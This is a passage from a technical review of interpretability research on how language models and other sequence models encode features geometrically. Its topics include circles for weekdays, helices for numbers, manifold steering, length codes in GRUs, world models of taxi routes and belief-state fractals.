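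*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can be useful when features are correlated. If two features always occur together, a network with one dimension can give each a weight of 1/√2. Each feature then contributes ½ to its own readout and ½ to the other's, so both readouts are correct. The squared weights add up to 1, whereas two features that don't help each other need a weight of 1 each, for a squared total of 2. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours the shared arrangement.

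The team first trained networks of this type, with varying numbers of dimensions, on 12 artificial features that always had the same cyclic correlations. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, they arranged them in opposite pairs and removed the interference by setting negative results to zero. With 12, each feature had its own direction and the circle was gone.

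A later experiment used real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to the readout of "Christmas" cancel out.

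The geometry depends on the model's size and training as well as on the data. But compression may not always be needed to produce it. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that sequence models which memorise individual links learn a geometry that reflects the whole network of links, even when they have enough dimensions to avoid doing so and a lookup table would be just as compact. In a minimal two-layer model, they trace this to a preference for leading eigenvectors that comes from minimising the usual prediction loss. They leave open why it happens in deep models.

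### Trees, chords and stars

Categories such as "animal" and "bird" form a tree. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) counted the steps between words in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. They found that the average entry of M fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps. They also prove that, for a regular tree with this property, the eigenvectors split the categories from coarse to fine.

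The example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The fitted entry for words d steps apart is 1.967·e^(−1.235·d), which is about 0.17 for "bird" and "fish" but only 0.01 for "bird" and "flower". The eigenvector that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, and the two that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees have eigenvalues of about 1.8. A model with few dimensions would therefore distinguish animals from plants before it distinguished birds from fish.

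Many trees sampled from WordNet matched this prediction well above chance, both in word vectors and in the unembedding of Gemma 2B. In later work on Gemma, Park and colleagues reported that the offset from a category to a subcategory, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly orthogonal to the vector for the category. They attributed this to the vectors' function, since changing a bird into a fish shouldn't change whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from co-occurrence alone, so the angles are poor evidence that such a function shaped the geometry. Nava and Wyart also conclude that function doesn't drive the geometry, but their result can't establish this for a language model, where co-occurrence and function could both be at work.

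*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from cycles to other symmetries. In Bach's 371 chorales, how often two chords occur together stays roughly the same if both are transposed or inverted. A co-occurrence matrix with exactly this symmetry has only 19 free numbers instead of 300, yet it explains 82% of the variation in the actual matrix. The theory then predicts that the 24 major and minor chords lie on two interleaved circles, in the order of the circle of fifths. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

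For stars and constellations, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, the three leading coordinates should place the objects on a sphere, and the next five should vary across it as waves of higher frequency. The activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter language model, showed this pattern for 188 objects, and so did the activations of four of the six other models examined.

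Storan and colleagues looked for similar structure in astronomy books rather than in the text the models had learned from. They found a weaker version of the sphere in four star guides (an average similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects). They had selected these four from 24 books because their word counts already reflected positions in the sky. A general Wikipedia sample 130 times as long had almost no such signal. Some text therefore has the right kind of statistics, but the link to Mistral's training data is a conjecture. Storan and colleagues also point out that many families of words have no such symmetry.

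### How often a fact appears

The theories so far concern which words appear together more often than chance predicts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how the raw number of times words appear together relates to linearity in transformers. It covers 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data is public.

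Their definition of linearity covers more than a constant offset. In "Miles Davis plays the", s is the activation at the name in a middle layer, and o is the final activation, which produces "trumpet". The relation between musicians and their instruments is linear if one matrix W and one vector b give o ≈ W·s + b for all musicians. The team estimated W from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o. They then used W to edit s, to try to make the model name a different musician's instrument, and counted how often this worked. They considered a relation almost perfectly linear if the edit worked more than 90% of the time.

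For the OLMo models, they reconstructed the training batches and counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred in the same training sequence, at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training. For GPT-J, they had to rely on counts of co-occurrences within whole documents.

| Model | Average co-occurrences above which relations were almost perfectly linear |
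|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Relations above the threshold were usually linear even at early checkpoints, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than the amount of training. The success of the edits correlated more strongly with co-occurrences (0.82) than with mentions of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). Some relations below the threshold were linear too.

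Three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size. More importantly, Merullo and colleagues compared common relations with rare ones, and didn't train models on data in which they had changed how often a fact appeared. Common relations may differ in other ways, such as appearing in more varied sentences. Models also know common facts better, and by the end of training the success rate of the edits was on average within 11 percentage points of the models' accuracy. The threshold may therefore partly mark the point at which a model learns the facts at all.

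Some evidence suggests that a model can recall facts correctly without encoding them linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits that assumed a linear encoding worked only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. Perhaps the model memorised these facts individually rather than finding a common rule, though only one other relation, between products and companies, showed a similarly large gap.

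These thresholds don't follow from the factorisation theory. Each entry of M measures how often a pair co-occurs relative to chance, so a rare pair can have as large an entry as a common one. Raw counts might matter because a model needs enough examples to distinguish a real association from a coincidence, but this explanation is a guess.

### From words to computed states

The training-data explanation has a clear advantage over those based on the usefulness of linear codes or on gradient descent, because one calculation accounts for both flat and curved encodings. Independent attributes produce parallelograms, cycles produce circles, and trees produce successive splits. The explanation also makes predictions that could easily have failed, such as the ripples in the curve of years.

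Linear features depend on how a model compares words as well as on the statistics of the data. Word2vec compares words only through dot products, and this turns the terms of the matrix into coordinates that add. A method that compared words in another way could turn the same counts into a different geometry. The data explanation therefore complements the unembedding explanation, which also relies on dot products.

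The theorems concern word vectors, and the main evidence that they extend to language models is that plots of the two look similar. The extension is plausible for the embedding and unembedding, which have one fixed vector per token. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) partly supports it with a simplified model of next-token prediction in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. Karkada and colleagues (2026) also cite evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones, so later computation may build on this early geometry. However, the theory relies on a table of word counts, so it can't explain how context changes the activations in the middle layers. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma's circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

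The gap is clearer in Othello-GPT. Counts of which moves occur close together might reveal something about the board's layout, but not who owns square D3 in a particular game, because that depends on the order of all the moves so far.

The explanation still fails if we replace words with whole games and factor a matrix that has a row for each sequence of moves and a column for each possible next move. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, and then their ideal predictions and rows are identical. The matrix therefore contains less information than the board that probes find in the middle layers, so its leading eigenvectors can't explain why the network encodes every disc linearly.

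## Which encodings do not follow a single direction?

Lee and colleagues list circles for weekdays, spirals for numbers, and a code based on vector length as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. These encodings differ greatly in how far they depart from linearity. The circles and spirals take up several dimensions, but weighted sums can still decode them. Linear readouts cannot decode the length code, even though it is a sum of vectors.

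### Weekdays and months on a circle

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open language models, can often complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the tests in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Mistral solved 31 of 49 such problems with weekdays and 125 of 144 with months, and Llama solved 29 and 143. If α numbers the starting day from 0 to 6, two weighted sums of the activation at that day's name give approximately

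(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Months follow the same formula with 12 instead of 7. Each day is a corner of a regular polygon, so a linear readout can also separate any one day from the other six.

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced these two coordinates with those of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the logit of the answer for the inserted day was on average 2.58 higher than that of the original answer, or odds of about 13 to 1. When the team inserted points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on their angle. GPT-2 has similar circles but solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems, so a model can have the circle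 without being able to calculate with it.

Because the days of the week form a cycle, no encoding that distinguishes them can represent moving forward by one day as adding the same vector v each time. Seven steps would add 7v and also return to the starting day, so v would have to be zero, and all seven days would have the same encoding.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. They modelled the activation at a number a as

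h(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C converts the list's nine entries into an activation. The first entry rises steadily with a, and the other eight form pairs that each go around a circle once every T numbers, which gives a generalised helix. For example, the circle with T = 10 represents the last digit of a. Lee and colleagues list the helix as a final-layer code, but in GPT-J it is already present after the first layer.

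For the causal test, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation at that number with various approximations of the activation for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The results at the best layer were:

| Replacement | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| actual activation | 8.34 |
| helix | 7.21 |
| circles only | 6.83 |
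| first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. But the principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix misses.

GPT-J's representations of numbers also lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit). Yet when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding their positions on this line, they got under 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80%. The line is not precise enough for addition. By a rough calculation, an R² of 0.997 for numbers from 0 to 99 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which grows to about 2.2 when two numbers are added. The error must stay below ½ to pick out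 the right integer, which happens only about 18% of the time if errors are normally distributed. On the circle with T = 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so an error is much less likely to change the last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by combining rotations, as you add hours on a clock. They found feed-forward layers in GPT-J that take in the helices that encode the two numbers and produce the helix for their sum, but they could not isolate the exact computation.

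### Counting characters along a curve

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the next token has to know when a line is full. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. This result might suggest that the model stores the count along one direction.

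The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, μ(c), instead of following a single direction, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Probe accuracy does not reveal this curve. If the counts were evenly spread, a probe with an R² of 0.985 would have a typical error of about 5 characters, the same error that Gurnee and colleagues report for a set of 150 probes, one for each count.

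For the causal test, they used a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and changed its activation h to

h − μ(42) + μ(c)

for various counts c. They did this at three early layers and adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the curve's subspace greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

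The extra dimensions are useful because the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention compares vectors through dot products. If the count i and the width k were each encoded as a single number, the dot product would be proportional to i·k, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak where the line is nearly full. If they are encoded as angles θ_i and θ_k on a circle, a matrix can rotate one of them by φ, and the dot product becomes cos(θ_i + φ − θ_k). With a suitable φ, this is largest when the count is slightly below the width.

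Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the full curve. The probe directions for counts and widths have cosine similarities of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but one head's matrices align them almost perfectly, with a small offset. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real data, a boundary derived from average activations ranked a place with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time. The curve therefore helps the model produce an answer that can be read linearly.

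### Steering around the curve

If the values of a feature lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through activations that the model rarely produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the consequences in Llama 3.1 8B, on questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is the position along the curve. They then moved the activation from one average, h₀ = s(u₀), to another, h₁ = s(u₁), in two ways:

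straight: (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

curved: s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

As t rises from 0 to 1, a curved path from Monday to Thursday should make Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer on the way. Curved steering did produce such ordered transitions. Straight steering made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs along each path were from the model's normal outputs:

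| Answers | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The reverse experiment was a search for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The paths it found followed the fitted curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

The skipped days suggest that the days differ in more dimensions than the plane of the circle. A flat circle alone would not explain the skipping, because a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order. Suppose later layers score each day by a dot product with that day's vector, and all these vectors have length 1. Halfway along the line, Tuesday and Wednesday would each score 0.20 on a flat circle, while Monday and Thursday would each score 0.05. If the seven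 days had orthogonal directions instead, Monday and Thursday would each score 0.5 and the days between them would score 0.

The comparison also can't show whether the encoding is a curve. If each of the seven days had its own orthogonal direction, the code would be entirely linear, but steering in a straight line would still skip days, and a path through the averages would still visit them. The experiment shows only that the days don't lie in order along one direction.

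Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose concepts that have a known order and appear directly in the output. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, did without labelled averages and a prescribed shape, but they too tested arithmetic tasks. For more abstract behaviours, the evidence is indirect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between activations for contrasting answers pointed in similar directions. Braun suggests that a single direction fails where the behaviour's encoding is nonlinear. But the differences could also point in different directions because a behaviour combines several linear features.

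### A code based on length

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that update a single activation after each token, to repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. A network with a 64-dimensional activation repeated 97% of sequences correctly. After reading the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, its activation is approximately

h = s₁·E(x₁) + s₂·E(x₂) + s₃·E(x₃) + …

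Each token has one vector E, whatever its position, and the scales s shrink along the sequence. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified version in which each scale is 0.4 times the previous one.

No fixed direction can read the second token. To see why, let w be the weights of a linear readout, and let a = w·E(A) and b = w·E(B) be its scores for tokens A and B.

| Sequence | Readout w·h | With a = 1, b = −1 |
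|---|---|---|
| A A | a + 0.4a | 1.4 |
| B A | b + 0.4a | −0.6 |
| A B | a + 0.4b | 0.6 |
| B B | b + 0.4b | −1.4 |

To detect an A in second place, the readout must score both "A A" and "B A" above "A B". Scoring "A A" above "A B" requires a > b, but scoring "B A" above "A B" requires b > a, so no choice of weights works in any number of dimensions, even with an added constant. But one can read the first token from the sign in the last column, subtract its contribution of 1 or −1, and read the second token from the remaining 0.4 or −0.4. The GRU seems to do something similar. It outputs the first token, receives that token as its next input, and removes its vector, which leaves the next token dominant.

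To test this account, the team replaced token A with token B at position j by adding s_j·(E(B) − E(A)), using vectors E and scales s_j learned for this purpose. They compared this with swapping linear subspaces, either one for each position or one for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the percentage of successful edits.

| Dimensions | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled difference |
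|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Only the networks with 64 or fewer dimensions relied on length alone. In the largest network, the scaled difference worked even though each position had its own subspace, so its success isn't enough to show that a network uses a length code. Csordás and colleagues think the scaled difference worked there because it can scale each coordinate differently and so imitate separate subspaces. Probes provide further evidence about the 64-dimensional network, where a linear probe was 1% accurate and a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer 4%, while a probe that removed one token at a time reached 97%.

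Csordás and colleagues attribute the length code to a lack of space, since 30 tokens in nine positions would need about 300 directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also trained 64-dimensional GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, and these solved the task with an encoding that a linear probe read with 89% accuracy. The length code appeared only when the network could remove each token after producing it. It also depends on reading the sequence in a fixed order, and the team did not test whether transformers learn it.

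### Which claims do these cases refute?

The curved codes and the length code fail opposite tests of linearity:

| Encoding | Linearly readable? | Constant offset? |
|---|---|---|
| weekday or month | yes | no |
| number | yes | no |
| character count | yes, approximately | no |
| token at a given position, by length | only the first token | yes |

In the last row, changing the second token from A to B always adds 0.4·(E(B) − E(A)), whatever the other tokens are. The length code is therefore a sum of fixed vectors, and researchers can edit it by adding a vector, as with the question feature in the two-dimensional example at the start.

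The circles, the helix and the character curve are counterexamples to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but they are consistent with Olah's revised definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which allows a feature to have several dimensions. The length code is the only one of these cases that is a counterexample to the strong form under both definitions. It uses the same direction for "A in first place" and "A in second place", which are different features, and a longer vector means an earlier position, not a more intense feature. None of these cases is a counterexample to the weak form.

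Othello-GPT's board also looked nonlinear until Nanda and colleagues labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours". A similar relative label, "next", helps a little here. While the GRU is repeating a sequence, the next token due is always linearly readable, because the output layer takes weighted sums. But the new Othello labels made every square linearly readable at once, whereas the GRU's later tokens can't be read linearly until it has removed the earlier ones.

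The proposed explanation for linearity that best fits these cases is the one based on what later computation can read. It explains the length code, since the output layer needs only one token at a time, and why GRUs without feedback learned a different encoding. It also fits the character curve, which attention heads can rotate with a single matrix. However, either geometry would have been hard to predict from this explanation.

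Circles for months and rippled curves for years follow from the statistics of the data, by the symmetry argument. The character curve has similar ripples, which Gurnee and colleagues reproduce by fitting many vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, into a few dimensions. But the model has to compute the count from the text, so the count can't come from a table of word co-occurrences. The helix's periods of 2, 5 and 10 suggest the influence of decimal notation, though Kantamneni and Tegmark don't derive them from text. The theorems about the last layer mostly concern yes-or-no concepts, so they have little bearing on any of these curves.

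### Is a curve just many linear features?

Defenders of linear features can reply that a curve is a sum of many linear features, each covering a short stretch. Gurnee and colleagues found ten such features for the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Two or three are active at a time, and the ten together reproduce the 150 average activations closely, with slight kinks.

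The algebra can't decide between the two descriptions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes an activation as

x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + …

where each S is a subspace and each f is a point in it. A one-dimensional feature is the special case in which f is a single number. Both descriptions are therefore sums, and they differ only in what counts as one feature. In a comment on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith warns that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis from awkward cases.

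Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on approximate versions of these conditions, and the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. These rankings support treating each circle as a unit, but the conditions are purely statistical and don't measure how the model uses it.

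The features that a sparse autoencoder finds may also reflect the method rather than the model. On an artificial circle, sparse autoencoders could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more features, each active less often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that individual features in Llama 3.1 8B reconstruct only local patches of a curve, and that the geometry is visible only in the whole group. If the number of features changes with the size of the autoencoder while the curve stays the same, the model more likely represents the curve than the separate features. The evidence for the character count is mixed, because Gurnee and colleagues found the same family of features in autoencoders of different sizes, though some of the features split.

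A stronger test is to predict values left out of the fit. A formula for a curve implies where a missing number should be, whereas a list of separate features doesn't. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with only the T = 100 circle to numbers that don't end in 3, and the omitted numbers were roughly where the formula predicted. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and used it to replace activations for the other 20%, where it still outperformed the principal components. These results favour a curve over separate features for numbers. Weekdays provide only seven values to test, but Mistral placed "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, as a continuous circle would predict.

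## How do sequence models encode larger worlds?

In an environment larger than a game board, a model has more to represent, including thousands of places, the connections between them, and often uncertainty about which situation the sequence has reached. Linear probes still recover many of these features. But in one transformer trained on taxi routes, a probe found the taxi's position almost perfectly, even though the routes the model produced implied a map of Manhattan with physically impossible streets. Two teams drew very different conclusions about what the model had learned.

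### A map that looked incoherent

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions, but does not name the intersections in between. They trained one model on shortest paths, another ("noisy") on shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal.

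Vafa and colleagues argue that a test of single moves can miss severe errors. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, yet it represents nothing about the board. Different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so the team tested longer continuations. For street routes, their compression test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one route but not after another that leads elsewhere.

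| Training routes | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The team also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in the wrong direction or passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a much better map, so random errors didn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. They concluded that their transformers were very far from recovering the true map.

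### Inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave 4,516 directions. At layer 18, picking the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activation identified the taxi's position 99.7% of the time on new routes, and a trained linear probe did so 98.1% of the time. Picking the nearest average also compares linear readouts, because the squared length of the activation is the same for every intersection and cancels.

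To test whether the model uses these directions, the team chose pairs of intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the goal but need different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the activation at layer 11 to

h − 1.5·u_X + 1.5·u_T

where u_X and u_T are the two directions. The edit succeeded if the model then chose the move that leads from T to the goal. In 200 test scenes it did so 93.0% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8.0% with the directions of random intersections. Over a larger set of scenes, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections tested, and in more than half the scenes for 94.0%. Edits that used the weights of the linear probe succeeded at most 59% of the time, another case in which the best direction for reading a feature is a poor one for changing it.

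Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal map includes streets. For each of the eight compass moves, they trained a linear probe to predict the direction representing the intersection that the move would reach. At intersections left out of the training, the probes picked the right one 89.2% of the time. In a causal test, they added an intersection's direction to an otherwise averaged activation and then gave the model a move. For 76.6% of streets, the direction of the correct next intersection grew more than that of any other intersection. They call the internal map highly faithful, a description that fits the results for intersections better than those for streets.

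Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the model's activations in which the angle gives the bearing of the taxi's destination, much like the circle of weekdays, with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the angle to a bearing of their choice, the taxi travelled roughly in that direction. When they removed the plane, the model reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%, but over 99% of its moves were still legal.

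### How overlapping directions cause illegal moves

The 4,516 directions have 90% of their variance in only 244 of the 1,600 dimensions. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, so the model stores intersections in superposition. This should work, since a taxi is at only one intersection at a time, but it leaves less margin for error.

Let w be the readout of an activation along the true intersection's direction. If the direction of a wrong intersection has cosine similarity c with the true one, its readout is c·w + n, where n comes from the rest of the activation. The wrong intersection therefore has the larger readout when

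n > (1 − c)·w

In Beckmann and colleagues' measurements, a typical harmless error has a w of 360 and a c of 0.65, so n only has to exceed 126. A wrong intersection with a c of 0.38 would need an n above 223. In a typical error that leads to an illegal move, however, w is 244, so an intersection with a c of 0.38 needs an n above only 151. When the position signal is weak, the model can therefore confuse the true intersection with ones whose directions are much less similar.

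The errors at a c of 0.65 are mostly harmless because the model gives similar directions to intersections with the same legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average of the group with exactly the same legal moves than to any other group's average. So a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually legal at the true one too. The model also reads its position from several earlier points on the route, so it can recover after a few moves.

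The position signal is weakest late in a route when the goal is still far away. Training routes start a median of 9 moves from the goal, but those in the map reconstruction started 32 moves away. In a replication of that test, taxis that had made at least 60 moves and still had 20 to go accounted for 5.4% of positions and 57% of the illegal moves. On ordinary routes, 0.1% of positions were of this kind. Vafa and colleagues' comparison map had errors spread at random instead of concentrated on these long routes, which may be why it looked so much better.

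The model fails the compression test for similar reasons. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the activations gave the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs on which the model failed the test. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When the team kept the routes but moved the goal further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Adding the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the model's overall compression score from 0.524 to 0.691, and the share of reconstruction routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. A weak position signal therefore explains much of the failure, though probably not all of it.

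The two teams disagree less than it seems. Vafa and colleagues say a model recovers a world when it accepts exactly the sequences possible in that world, which the random-walk model does not. Beckmann and colleagues show that the model fails this test even though it has most of the map and uses it. So incoherent behaviour is poor evidence that a model lacks the parts of a world model.

The models trained on shortest paths show that it is also unsafe to infer a good map from a high probe score. Vafa and colleagues' linear probes scored 91% on the shortest-path model and 92% on the noisy shortest-path model. Yet Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in these models with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that a score averaged over routes mostly reflects busy intersections. The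 maps in these two models do seem to be poor, despite the high average probe scores.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A taxi's route determines where it is, but many sequences don't fully determine the situation that produced them. The standard model for this is a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between states that an observer can't see and produces a token at each step with probabilities that depend on the state. The best an observer can do is keep a probability for each state and update these probabilities after every token. Together, the probabilities are called the observer's belief state.

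Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process with three states. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the new state's own letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or either other letter with probability 0.075. Suppose the observer starts with no information and receives A and then B:

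| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| allow for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| multiply by the probability of B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| divide by the total (0.163): after B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 keeps a probability of 36% because the process rarely moves.

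Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it, so longer sequences produce copies within copies, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer with 64-dimensional activations to predict the next letter, then fitted a linear map from its last activation to the three probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the sequences also worked on the rest. When the team assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

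In this process, the next-letter probabilities determine the belief, so the probe might only be recovering the model's output. A second process produces two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 if they differ. It avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences in next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). Training on the next token can favour keeping these states distinct because the differences between them affect later predictions.

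This second result is weaker evidence for linear encoding than the fractal. The probe succeeded only when it combined the activations of all layers. No component of a transformer reads all layers at once, so the network itself can't use such a readout. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the model uses the beliefs. They cite a hand-built transformer that solves the two-bit task perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear code, and some property of training must favour one.

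*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a transformer can compute beliefs without updating them one token at a time. In the three-state process, the information from a single letter decays by a constant factor per step. In the table, A raises the probability of state 1 by 0.517 above its starting value, and allowing for a move reduces that increase to 0.439, or 85% of its original size. Attention can reproduce this decay by adding one vector per earlier letter, with weights that shrink at the same rate. The sum treats each letter's evidence separately, so it only approximates the true beliefs and forms a different fractal. In a one-layer transformer, the feed-forward network then converts this fractal into the correct one.

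The finding extends beyond transformers and simple processes. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) recovered the predicted geometry linearly from recurrent networks. They included processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. An observer can still summarise the past of these processes in a few numbers, using the mathematics of quantum states, and the networks encoded these summaries.

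### Many hidden states at once

A realistic world has many parts, and the number of ways their states can combine grows quickly as parts are added. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on a single stream of 432 possible tokens, which combined five independent hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. Nothing in a token shows that it has five components. A belief about all combinations requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while separate beliefs about each process require only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, and each process had roughly its own plane, nearly orthogonal to the others. Wider networks gave similar results, even though they had room for all 242 numbers.

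The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are false, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they added dimensions later, which reduced the loss. This is good evidence that training is biased toward encoding the processes separately, even when encoding them jointly would give better predictions. The unembedding may contribute to this bias, because when the processes are independent, the log probability of a token is a sum with one term per process, which dot products can easily compute.

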